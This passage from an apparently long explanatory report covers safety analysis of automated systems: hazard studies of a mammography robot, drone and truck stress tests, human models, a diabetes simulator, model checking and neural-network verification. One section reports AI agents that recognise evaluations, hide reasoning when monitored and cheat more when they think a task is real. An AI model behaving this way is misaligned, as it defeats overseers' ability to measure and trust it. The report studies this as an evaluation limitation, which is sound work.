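| Wrong duration | The patient reports discomfort too late | The exposure continues when it should stop |

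Finally, the analyst looks for causes. A person may give an unsafe command because feedback was missing or late, they misunderstood what the machine was doing, or the instructions were poor. The analyst turns these causes into design rules. For example, if a hurried radiographer might trigger the X-ray too early, the machine should block it until the patient is still.

### What the study of the mammography robot found

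In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) worked with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists, lawyers and people with limited mobility. They divided an imaging session into eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

They used STPA only for what the radiographer and the patient do, and found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of which they gave their highest hazard level. Many could occur while the robot was detecting the patient's posture or moving its arms. The radiographer's errors mostly involved timing, attention and too much trust in the robot, such as approving a planned movement without checking its safety margins. Patients might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or be unable to say that they were in pain. The researchers also listed seven general patterns of error that could occur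 at any stage.

For the robot's own behaviour, the analysts used SHARD, a method that applies five guide words to each step: omission, commission (acting when it should not), early, late and value (a wrong number or amount). Their table has 77 deviations, 33 of them at the highest level. Seven of the 12 "early" entries are at that level, including moving the arms or taking the X-ray before the patient is ready. Ten of the 14 "late" entries are only annoyances, and the two at the highest level are detecting a fault late and obeying a request to stop late. This robot should therefore usually wait when it is unclear what to do, unless the question is whether to stop.

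The researchers used both analyses to tighten all 19 original requirements and add eight new ones. The requirement that the robot respond to the radiographer within a second now applies only after the robot has finished starting up and confirmed that the patient is ready and in a valid posture. A new rule keeps the X-ray locked until the patient and the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

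These rules bring back the problems of thresholds and approvals. Someone has to decide how much movement to allow. If the limit is too strict, a patient with a tremor might have to hold a tiring position while the robot waits, and might never get an image. People can also start giving the extra confirmations out of habit, as people who supervise coding agents do.

One new rule may create a hazard. It requires the arms to move to a safe posture with low force and low stiffness after a fault or an interruption. But the researchers gave their highest hazard level to withdrawing support from a patient who still depends on it, and for some patients, arms that hold their position might be safer. The designers would need to put the new rules through the same analysis to find such conflicts.

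All these results come from a model of the session and from expert judgment, since no clinic uses the robot yet. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore treat the revised requirements as a basis for testing and do not claim that the robot is safe.

### Which method finds more?

Stefanakos and colleagues report a common view that STPA finds the causes that older methods find, and others too. They found 77 deviations with SHARD and 35 unsafe control actions with STPA, but these counts cannot show whether that view is right, because they deliberately gave each method a different part of the problem. Both lists include taking the X-ray before the patient is still and using the wrong exposure settings.

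The differences between the lists are more informative than the totals. Using SHARD, the researchers found that a stop command could reach only some of the motors, leaving part of the robot moving. Using STPA, they found that a radiographer could load the wrong patient's profile. They believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but testing it would have required applying both methods to the whole system.

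A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better. One analyst may split a problem into five entries that another would combine, and many trivial entries can distract a team from a hazard that could be fatal.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that SHARD works only as well as its analysts' imagination and thoroughness, and their ratings show how much judgment is involved. They gave the highest hazard level to failing to request a repeat of a poor image, but a low one to ending the session before taking all the required images. Either mistake could leave doctors without an image they need. A second, independent team might have rated them differently, but the study had only one team.

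The MCAS case shows the same limit. In an STPA, analysts consider commands that last too long or come at the wrong time, which leads quickly to repeated activation, at least for someone who knows about the crashes. But Boeing's staff had already considered repeated activation and dismissed it, and they could have done the same in an STPA. A method can lead a team to the right question, but someone still has to check the answer against how people actually behave.

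Independent reviewers can help find these hazards. At Boeing, each system team assessed the safety of the system it designed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify an independent group that coordinated the assessments. It recommended that manufacturers have such a group, with the authority to influence the design.

### Components that learn

These methods are all harder to apply to trained networks, because analysts have no complete specification to check a network against and cannot read its rules the way they could read MCAS's.

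In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) suggest asking whether an output that leads to a hazard is accurate (close enough to the right answer or the best action) and whether it is expected (consistent with the performance that the developers required and saw in validation). The four combinations of answers are the *hazard contribution modes*.

| | Accurate | With error |
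|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car measures its position correctly, but from old lane markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors make a lane line seem further away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected | A drone turns left to avoid an aircraft coming head-on, often a good move, but the rules require both to turn right | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

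An accurate output can be dangerous because developers define accuracy for the component, while safety depends on the whole system. Suppose they count a network's distance estimate as accurate if it is within 10 cm, and the car passes through roadworks with only 5 cm to spare. An estimate that is 8 cm too long would count as accurate but could still put the car over the line. An FMEA of the network might miss this hazard because the network has not failed.

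The four modes also suggest different remedies. If the safety analysis has identified a danger, developers can include it in the training data or penalise it during training. They can do less in training about dangers that nobody foresaw, so for these Smith and colleagues put more weight on monitors that detect unsafe outputs and on backup systems built differently.

The categories are less clear in practice. Smith and colleagues call the old lane markings an "expected" case, even though the developers left them out of the training data, because a safety analysis would have identified such markings as a danger. The same accident could therefore have fallen under a different mode if the analysts had been less thorough. Smith and colleagues present the modes as a guide to thinking, for use alongside FMEA, and do not analyse how a learned component interacts with other components.

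The ML FMEA of Schmitt and colleagues examines the process that produces the network. It divides this process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. These are some examples:

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request comes late, so the data are from the wrong season | Specify the season, place and weather |
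| Import data | Readings from different sensors do not line up in time | Add time stamps and compare the sensors |
| Deploy the model | The model learns something wrong during use | Switch off learning during use |
| Validate the model | The test data are derived from the training data | Collect a separate set |

The team scores each line for severity, frequency and detection, as in an ordinary FMEA. The table gives developers and safety engineers a shared record, which they can check after an accident for the step that went wrong. It also fills a gap in current standards, which call for analysis of the training process but give little guidance on how to do it.

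Some of the suggested remedies are weak. For features that capture the data poorly, the template recommends documenting how the team transformed the data, which would help someone trace the mistake later but would not prevent it. The list for the training step covers a badly chosen algorithm, poor settings, and models that fit the training data too closely or too loosely, but not a reward that leaves out the operator's effort or safety. A robot that makes a worker lean forward for every part could therefore pass that step. The validation step includes a warning against unrepresentative tests, so it would be more likely to reveal a robot trained only with copies of itself.

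Schmitt and colleagues had not yet demonstrated the method on a real project, so their paper doesn't show how many hazards it would catch. Other engineers have adapted STPA for policies trained by trial and error. Their method, RL-STPA, combines the analysis with simulation.

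## What can simulation and trials show?

An analyst cannot read a trained policy's rules but can run the policy many times in a simulator and record when it fails. RL-STPA starts from losses and hazards, as ordinary STPA does, but uses such runs to look for their causes. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a simulated drone that has to deliver a package in a forest.

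### Testing a drone in rising wind

The researchers trained the drone's policy on the whole mission for 20 million steps. They then divided the mission into three subtasks (flying towards the target, avoiding obstacles and landing) to test each one separately. Their published results cover obstacle avoidance. In this test, the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach the same distance on the other side.

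*Perturbation testing* means disturbing a machine on purpose and measuring how its performance changes. Here the main disturbance was wind.

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The paper reports 20 runs for some of the conditions, and every percentage in the table is consistent with that number. In another test, with three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance movements that were too weak with three trees, and either too weak or too strong in wind.

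The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of the same size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. For wider use, they planned 3 million more training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not report how the retrained drone performed.

The success rate does not show whether the drone kept a safe distance from obstacles. The researchers required it to stay at least 0.25 metres away and listed coming closer as a hazard. Even in calm air, where every run succeeded, the drone came closer than that, so a hazard occurred in conditions they judged safe.

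They also tested one tree with wind and three trees without it, but did not report a test of three trees with wind. Their method lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow motors and fog. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take about 7.8 million runs. Testers therefore have to leave out most combinations, which can hide a hazard. For example, leaving out the combination of a pull and an impact would have hidden the robot arm's oscillation, which occurred only when the two came together.

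### What 20 successes prove

Suppose the drone fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that it succeeds *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A drone that crashes on 14% of its flights, or about one in seven, has about a 5% chance of completing 20 test flights without a crash. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence if it would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. Twenty successes in 20 flights therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

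For small values of *p*, there is a simple shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the highest failure rate that *n* successes leave open is roughly

*p* = 3/*n*

Showing that a machine fails less than once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If each run lasted a minute, a single drone would have to fly nonstop for nearly six years. If it failed once along the way, it would need about 4.7 million runs in total, and none could include a second failure. Aviation often needs even more runs. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that reliably estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes billions of simulated encounters.

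In wind of 4.5 metres per second, the drone apparently failed in one run out of 20. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, so it doesn't show that the drone is safe in such wind. But the test is good evidence of a weakness in stronger wind, because failures rose from one at 4.5 metres per second to nine at 9 metres per second. If the wind made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time. The rise from nine failures to 12 at the highest wind speed could easily be chance. A small test can therefore reveal a large weakness, but it provides very little information about rare failures.

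All these calculations also assume that the runs resemble real use. A million successful runs in steady wind would rule out a high failure rate in steady wind, but the drone might still crash in the first gust.

### Searching for failures

Random runs seldom produce rare failures, so engineers also search for failures directly. In *falsification*, a program looks for any scenario in which the machine breaks a stated safety requirement. *Adaptive stress testing* is a form of falsification that favours likely scenarios. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it, a program learns by trial and error to choose disturbances that make the machine fail, such as bad weather, sensor noise or awkward movements by others. The program needs no information about how the machine works inside.

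Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used this method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The search program could change only where the truck perceived that vehicle to be, not where it actually was. The assumed perception errors grew with distance. With the vehicle 50 metres ahead, a typical error along the road was 2 metres.

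The search program scored better if it used likely errors. It lost points if a run ended without a collision, and it lost more the further the truck had stayed from the other vehicle. Grading misses by distance helped the program learn long before it caused its first crash.

The researchers compared this method with random errors and with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to generate patterns of errors. They repeatedly kept the 30% of patterns that brought the vehicles closest together and trained the network to produce more like them. The table shows the results after about 1,000 training runs for each search method.

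| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 2.3 cents |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | 52 cents |

Both tests used the same truck and manoeuvre, but the two programs selected different errors. The resulting percentages, 94.6% and 3.1%, therefore differ thirtyfold, and neither is the truck's failure rate. Only the random runs followed the assumed distribution of errors, and under that distribution the failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

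The number of collisions found matters less than what engineers can learn from them. Adaptive stress testing took little compute, but it tended to settle on one pattern of errors, and its collisions depended on much less likely errors than the diffusion model's did. The diffusion model's 300 runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could. In the other five, it could have stopped in time, so the fault was in the planning software, which engineers can repair.

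### From search results to a failure rate

Engineers can turn search results into a failure rate if they correct for the way the search chose its scenarios. In *importance sampling*, they weight each failure by its scenario's natural probability divided by its probability in the search. Suppose one pattern of sensor errors always causes a crash and occurs naturally in one run in a million. If the search produces this pattern in half its runs, half its runs end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of one in a million divided by one half, or 1 in 500,000. Multiplying the search's crash rate of one half by that weight gives the correct rate of one in a million. But if a different pattern also causes crashes and the search never tries it, the estimate will be too low.

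Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Engineers start with random runs and keep the 10% that came closest to a collision. They generate new runs similar to those, keep the closest 10%, and repeat until collisions are common. If this takes six stages, a collision would occur in about one in a million of the original random runs. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes about 6,000 runs instead of millions. *From Research to Practice* (2026) describes a version that first estimates from recorded traffic how common each kind of scenario is. Practitioners consulted for that review said they already used similar techniques, but that these work poorly when many details of a scenario can vary.

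Both methods depend on the natural probabilities that engineers put in. Warner and colleagues treated their distribution as a specification that a sensor would have to meet, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors, and reasoned that a better sensor would be at least as safe. However, they calculated the likelihood of a pattern as if each error were independent of the last, and real errors often persist. Suppose the truck crashes only if the sensor is wrong in the same direction ten times in a row, and each reading has a 10% chance of such an error. If the errors are independent, this happens once in 10 billion times. If a reflection off another car's paint causes the error and lasts for all ten readings, it happens about once in ten. A sensor could therefore meet a limit on the size of its errors and still be far more dangerous than it appears in the simulation.

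According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), some researchers report failure rates without evidence that these reflect what happens on the road. Failures found in a simulator may also not occur in the real machine. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) proposes running a few tests on the target machine to learn where the simulator's predictions are wrong, then using the corrected predictions to choose the next tests. In driving, object handling and four-legged walking, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other ways of choosing tests.

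### Putting a person in the simulator

The truck simulation had no operator sharing the task with the machine, but simulating most of the hazards in earlier sections would require a model of one. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain why this is the hardest part to build. Engineers design the machine and can describe its surroundings from their knowledge of the field, but they did not design the person. Many important factors, such as workload, trust and boredom, are also difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

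The table shows four common ways to represent the operator.

| Human model | How it responds | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reaction time | Correctly, after a set delay | Slow, wrong or missing responses |
| Control model | In proportion to the error it sees, after a delay | Confusion about what the machine is doing |
| Cognitive model | According to a program that simulates attention, memory and decisions | Anything the programmer did not know to include |
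| Learned imitation | Like the people in a set of recordings | Behaviour that is rare or absent in the recordings |

The simple simulated pilot that moves the stick in proportion to the error is a control model. It works well for oscillations, which depend on lag and gain, but it would be useless for predicting whether a pilot recognises a runaway stabilizer. The network that copied people playing Overcooked is a learned imitation. If one player in 1,000 does something dangerous, recordings of a few dozen players will probably not include it, so the network will probably not reproduce it.

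Cognitive models can include regularities that psychologists have measured. Under the Hick-Hyman law, the time added by choosing among equally likely responses is proportional to the logarithm of their number, so eight options add three times as much time as two. Under Fitts's law, the time to reach a target grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its distance to its width, so halving the width of a stop button slows the operator as much as doubling its distance.

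In another type of cognitive model, the simulated driver accumulates evidence of danger until it reaches a threshold, then acts. If the threshold is 10 units, a car ahead with bright brake lights might supply 5 units per second, and the driver would respond after two seconds. An unlit stationary car might supply 1 unit per second, and the driver would take ten seconds. A fixed reaction time measured with the brake lights would therefore be five times too short for the unlit car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites reviews that describe such models as the most promising explanation of how drivers take over from automation. It also notes that takeover times depend strongly on conditions.

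### How a wrong human model hides a hazard

Suppose a car gives its driver ten seconds to take over and crashes if the driver takes longer. A team simulates a driver who always needs three seconds. The car never crashes, and after a million runs the team can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below 3 in a million.

Another team simulates drivers whose reaction times vary. Half need more than three seconds, and 16% need more than five. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, about 0.9% of drivers need more than ten seconds, and the same car crashes in about nine takeovers out of 1,000. The typical driver is the same in both teams' models, so comparing the models with the average of real reaction times would not show which is right. According to the reviews cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic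 Driving*, most research still reports mainly averages.

The first team could not have found the problem by doing more runs, because no run included a slow driver. Similarly, if a simulation used Boeing's assumption that pilots would fully trim out each MCAS movement, no simulated flight could show the movements adding up.

Wang and Pinto observe that safety analyses have traditionally included the operator only as someone who deals with the machine's failures. They argue that an analysis should also model how operators themselves can fail. Designers can vary the human model as deliberately as the drone test varied the wind. If a machine is safe with a driver who reacts in three seconds but dangerous with one who takes six, the designers know that its safety depends on reaction time, even if they don't yet know how fast real drivers react.

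### A simulator of patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. An automatic controller reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much can make it dangerously low (*hypoglycemia*). Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it.

According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the FDA accepted a computer simulator of such patients in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator, which contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each virtual patient is a set of equations for glucose, insulin and digestion, with values drawn from distributions that describe real patients. The simulator also simulates sensor and pump errors. *Diabetes Technology* reports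 that it can simulate a day of treatment for one patient in under two seconds, so a day for all 300 takes at most about ten minutes.

This simulator is unusually useful for judging models of humans because researchers have compared it with real patients several times. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results and reports that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycemia, so a controller that gave slightly too much insulin could have looked safe. In 2013, the developers changed how simulated insulin acts when glucose is already low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes these changes as based on new studies of the body's response to low glucose.

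The new version had the opposite problem. Researchers tested it with 22-hour glucose records, 24 from patients using a controller and 24 from patients without one. They gave the real insulin doses to the virtual adults and selected the adult who best matched each patient. This selection should have favoured the simulator, yet it still significantly overestimated the time patients spent in hypoglycemia. In a later comparison with 47 patients, the real patients were about 30% less sensitive to insulin than the virtual ones. This may explain the overestimate, because the same dose lowered a virtual patient's glucose too far. An error in this direction is less dangerous, but it can lead designers to choose a controller that gives too little insulin and leaves real patients' glucose too high.

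The simulator also left out parts of daily life. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. A 2017 version corrected this. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the simulator did not model physical activity, which can cause hypoglycemia. Tests on it therefore could not show how a controller behaves when its user exercises.

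Resalat and colleagues built a different simulator that includes exercise. They compared 20 virtual patients with 20 real ones of similar weight and insulin needs, using the same controllers and meals for three and a half days. The table shows averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| | Virtual patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range, insulin only | 78.1 ± 5.1% | 74.3 ± 8.1% |
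| Time in hypoglycemia, insulin only | 3.4 ± 1.3% | 2.8 ± 1.7% |
| Time in target range, insulin and glucagon | 75.6 ± 5.5% | 71.9 ± 10.9% |
| Time in hypoglycemia, insulin and glucagon | 0.9 ± 0.8% | 1.3 ± 1.0% |

None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two groups performed comparably. With 20 people, though, a test can easily miss a moderate difference. The standard deviations were also larger for real patients in every row. On insulin alone, a virtual patient two standard deviations below average would spend about 68% of the time in the target range, compared with about 58% for a real one. A simulator can therefore closely match the average patient's results while overestimating how well the patients who most need protection will do.

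These virtual patients also simulate only the body, while a real patient helps operate the pump by announcing meals, estimating their carbohydrates and responding to alarms. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that testers can simulate unannounced meals, wrong carbohydrate estimates and lost sensor signals, including cases that would be too dangerous to try on people. But the testers have to think of each mistake themselves. They would not learn from the equations that patients fail to notice when a pump has switched to a simpler mode.

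The simulator is useful for trying extreme situations and rejecting poor controllers early. If a controller harms virtual patients, designers have good reason to change it before anyone wears it. But *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients, so the next step for a controller that passes is a trial with people.

### Trials with people

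Real operators can make mistakes that no programmer thought of. But they usually know they are in a trial, and often know what it is about. The airline pilots in NASA's study, for example, expected the event and would probably have responded even more slowly if it had surprised them.

Researchers can surprise each person only once or twice in a trial, because most people start watching for failures after the first one. If 20 drivers each experience ten failures, the researchers get 200 reaction times, but only 20 come from surprised drivers. Averaging all 200 would probably make drivers look faster than they are when a failure surprises them. Researchers who want to measure reactions to surprise should therefore analyse each person's first failure separately, or give each person only one.

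Much of the evidence on takeovers comes from driving simulators in which the car requests a takeover and researchers measure the driver's response time from that request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out that drivers of partly automated cars often step in without any request. The study therefore used recordings of ordinary driving and measured the time from the driver's first action to the automation's disengagement. Such recordings show what people do when nobody has told them to expect a problem, but they contain few serious emergencies, and researchers cannot repeat the same event with different drivers.

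Practice can also distort a comparison. Suppose every participant uses the old version of a robot in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. If they do better in the afternoon, the new version may be better, or they may just have learned the task. The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with each version. This works less well if one version teaches a habit that causes errors with the other, so a separate group for each version is safer in that case.

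Over time, practice can make an operator less careful. Uber's operator in Tempe had driven the same loop 73 times, and a laboratory session of an hour or two cannot reproduce that much repetition. A machine could pass a short trial because its operators were still paying attention, then become dangerous after months of reliable work.

Small samples are an even greater problem with people than with simulated drones, because repeating a test on the same person adds little information about others. Suppose one person in 20 always misunderstands a certain alarm. A trial with 20 people has a 36% chance of including no such person, and giving each participant ten alarms doesn't change this. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, researchers need 59 participants.

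Trials also need participants who resemble the eventual users. The 20 patients in Resalat and colleagues' comparison were between 27 and 45 years old, so the results could not show how a child or an 80-year-old would manage the same controller. For machines that need training to operate, testers often use experienced staff, who are probably the least likely to be confused by the design.

### Releasing a machine in stages

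Developers can limit the harm from a hazard they have missed by starting trials with a few closely supervised users. Insulin controllers usually go from simulation to a controlled laboratory and then to patients' homes. The trial that Resalat and colleagues used combined the last two stages. Patients spent the first and fourth days at the hospital, with known meals and planned exercise. They spent the days in between outside the hospital.

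The 3/*n* rule also applies to hours of use. After *T* hours without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 3/*T* per hour, at 95% confidence. If the next stage is *k* times as long, the expected number of incidents in it could be as high as

(3/*T*) × *kT* = 3*k*

After a stage without incidents, a tenfold expansion could bring up to 30 incidents, and a doubling up to six, however long the previous stage was. These are upper limits, and the real number may well be zero. But they suggest that developers should expand slowly if a single incident could kill someone.

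A hazard that causes one incident per 100,000 hours has about a 90% chance of causing none in a first stage of deployment lasting 10,000 hours. If the developer then expands to a million hours, the hazard will cause about ten incidents. With smaller steps, the developer would probably see the first incident or two before most of the later users had the machine.

This works only if later use resembles earlier use. Any number of safe miles at 25 mph, for example, would provide little evidence about how safe it is to drive at 45 mph. The developer must also hear about incidents and act on them quickly.

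### When the machine recognises the test

Unlike a drone or a truck, an AI agent built on a language model may notice that a task looks artificial and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor such agents are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

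An agent that considers whether it is in a test does not necessarily behave differently. But if it does, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of tasks that it believes are real and in 1% of tasks that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

The testers would underestimate the real rate by a factor of about seven, and with more runs their estimate would converge on the wrong rate. AISI names this awareness as an important limitation of its evaluations because it can make the results unreliable.

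Testers can partly measure how an agent's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior by running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task designed to tempt agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the statement and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the results tentative, and they come from adding one sentence to the prompt of one task. Similar rates also don't rule out an effect, because an agent that has already guessed it is being tested may behave the same way when told. In that case, neither rate shows how the agent behaves in real use.

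## Which hazards can be ruled out by proof or by built-in limits?

A *formal proof* about a controller shows that the machine never reaches the hazard from any state in a given set, as long as certain assumptions hold. Testing is weaker because it can only show that failures are rare in the situations someone tried. Wang and Pinto explain that a formal proof covers every environment in the model, while a simulation covers only the scenarios that engineers run.

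The usual proof needs a set of states S that meets three conditions:

1. The machine starts in S.
2. From any state in S, every step that the assumptions allow leads to another state in S.
3. S contains no hazardous state.

The machine can then never leave S, however long it runs.

A proof rules out a hazard only when its assumptions hold. Suppose engineers want to prove that MCAS, which moves the 737 MAX's stabilizer down from 6 units in steps of 2.5, can never push it below 3. The proof succeeds if they assume that pilots always trim the stabilizer all the way back after each step. But if pilots recover only 1.5 units each time, the stabilizer reaches 2.5 in the second cycle, even though the proof's logic is valid. The passivity guarantee for hand-guided robots similarly assumes that the person's arm is passive.

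### Checking an autopilot's modes

Proofs are easiest for *mode logic*, the rules by which a machine switches between ways of operating, because it has a limited number of states. A *model checker* is a program that tries every possible order of events and looks for a state that breaks a stated rule. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied one to a confusing mode change in the MD-88 airliner's autopilot.

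The case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that ends a climb. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. The autopilot resumed climbing but would no longer stop at 5,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. In a real flight, another aircraft might have been at that altitude. The only sign that the capture had disarmed was a display window that went blank.

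Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether the capture was armed. A pilot might reasonably believe that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. A third variable represented this belief. The model checker, Murφ, searched for any sequence of events after which the belief did not match the autopilot's state. It took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer to find the sequence seen in the simulator.

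Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same case by hand and suggested a repair. Rushby checked that too, and then his own revisions.

| Version of the logic | Sequence that Murφ found | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the capture, get near the altitude, select a climb rate | The pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but it keeps climbing |
| Leveson and Palmer's repair | Arm the capture, select altitude hold | The pilot thinks the capture is still armed, but it is not |
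| Rushby's first revision | Arm the capture, get near the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks the capture is off, but the aircraft is still levelling off |
| Rushby's second revision | None | None |

In the last version, the capture button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. Rushby made this change to both the autopilot and the pilot's belief, so the "no error" result depends on pilots knowing that the button is disabled then, and a pilot who didn't know could still be surprised.

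Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. When the model included a light showing whether the capture was armed, and the pilot looked at it before every action, the checker found no case in which the pilot would misjudge an action's effect.

Finding the original surprise is weak evidence for the method, because Rushby already knew about it. Finding the problem in the repair is better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported it, although they had warned that their repair might have side effects. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the results are about his model. The method covers only mismatches between what the pilot believes and what the machine does, so it would not reveal that a pilot was too busy to look at the light.

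### Proofs about neural networks

A network has too many possible inputs for a tool to test each one, so the tool calculates with ranges instead. Many networks use units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a network feeds *x* into one such unit and −*x* into another, then adds the results, with *x* between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a tool that adds the ranges gets a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. It cannot prove from these ranges alone that the sum stays below 1.5.

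If the tool splits the problem at zero, one unit always outputs zero in each half. The sum is then at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. Splitting makes the answer more precise, but in the worst case each round doubles the number of pieces, producing about a billion after 30 rounds.

An annual competition shows what current tools can handle. In 2025, eight teams took part and the regular track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). By 2026, the regular track had 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a rule for the outputs and a time limit. The table gives examples from 2026.

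| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | What a proof would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, combined with a model of what they control | 275 to about 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The controlled system stays safe or stable |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys set rules |
| Medium-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | A slightly altered image keeps its label |
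| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The same, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. It proved the rule in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in 1,182.

A network's size is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. For an image classifier, the proof usually covers only images almost identical to one photograph. In one set of problems, each colour value may change by at most 1/255. Such a proof would not show that a car recognises a pedestrian in dark clothes. For some of the small controllers, a proof covers every state within the allowed range, which comes much closer to ruling out a hazard. But it still depends on the model of the controlled system. In one of these problems, a drone's movements are represented by a second small network trained to approximate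 them. The proof applies to this approximation, and a real drone may fly differently.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors and settled 3,108 problems, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Rounding is another problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

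### Run-time monitors

Engineers can avoid having to prove a complex controller safe by adding a simpler component that can overrule it. A *run-time monitor* checks the machine's state during operation and takes over near a safety limit. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor reacts in time and that its response is safe from that point, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The limit on the redesigned MCAS's total movement protects pilots in much the same way, regardless of the vane readings.

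*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple factory monitor that uses a laser scanner to watch an outer warning field and an inner protective field around a robot. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are clear. It slows linearly as a person crosses the warning field, so it moves at half speed when they are halfway across, and it stops when they reach the protective field.

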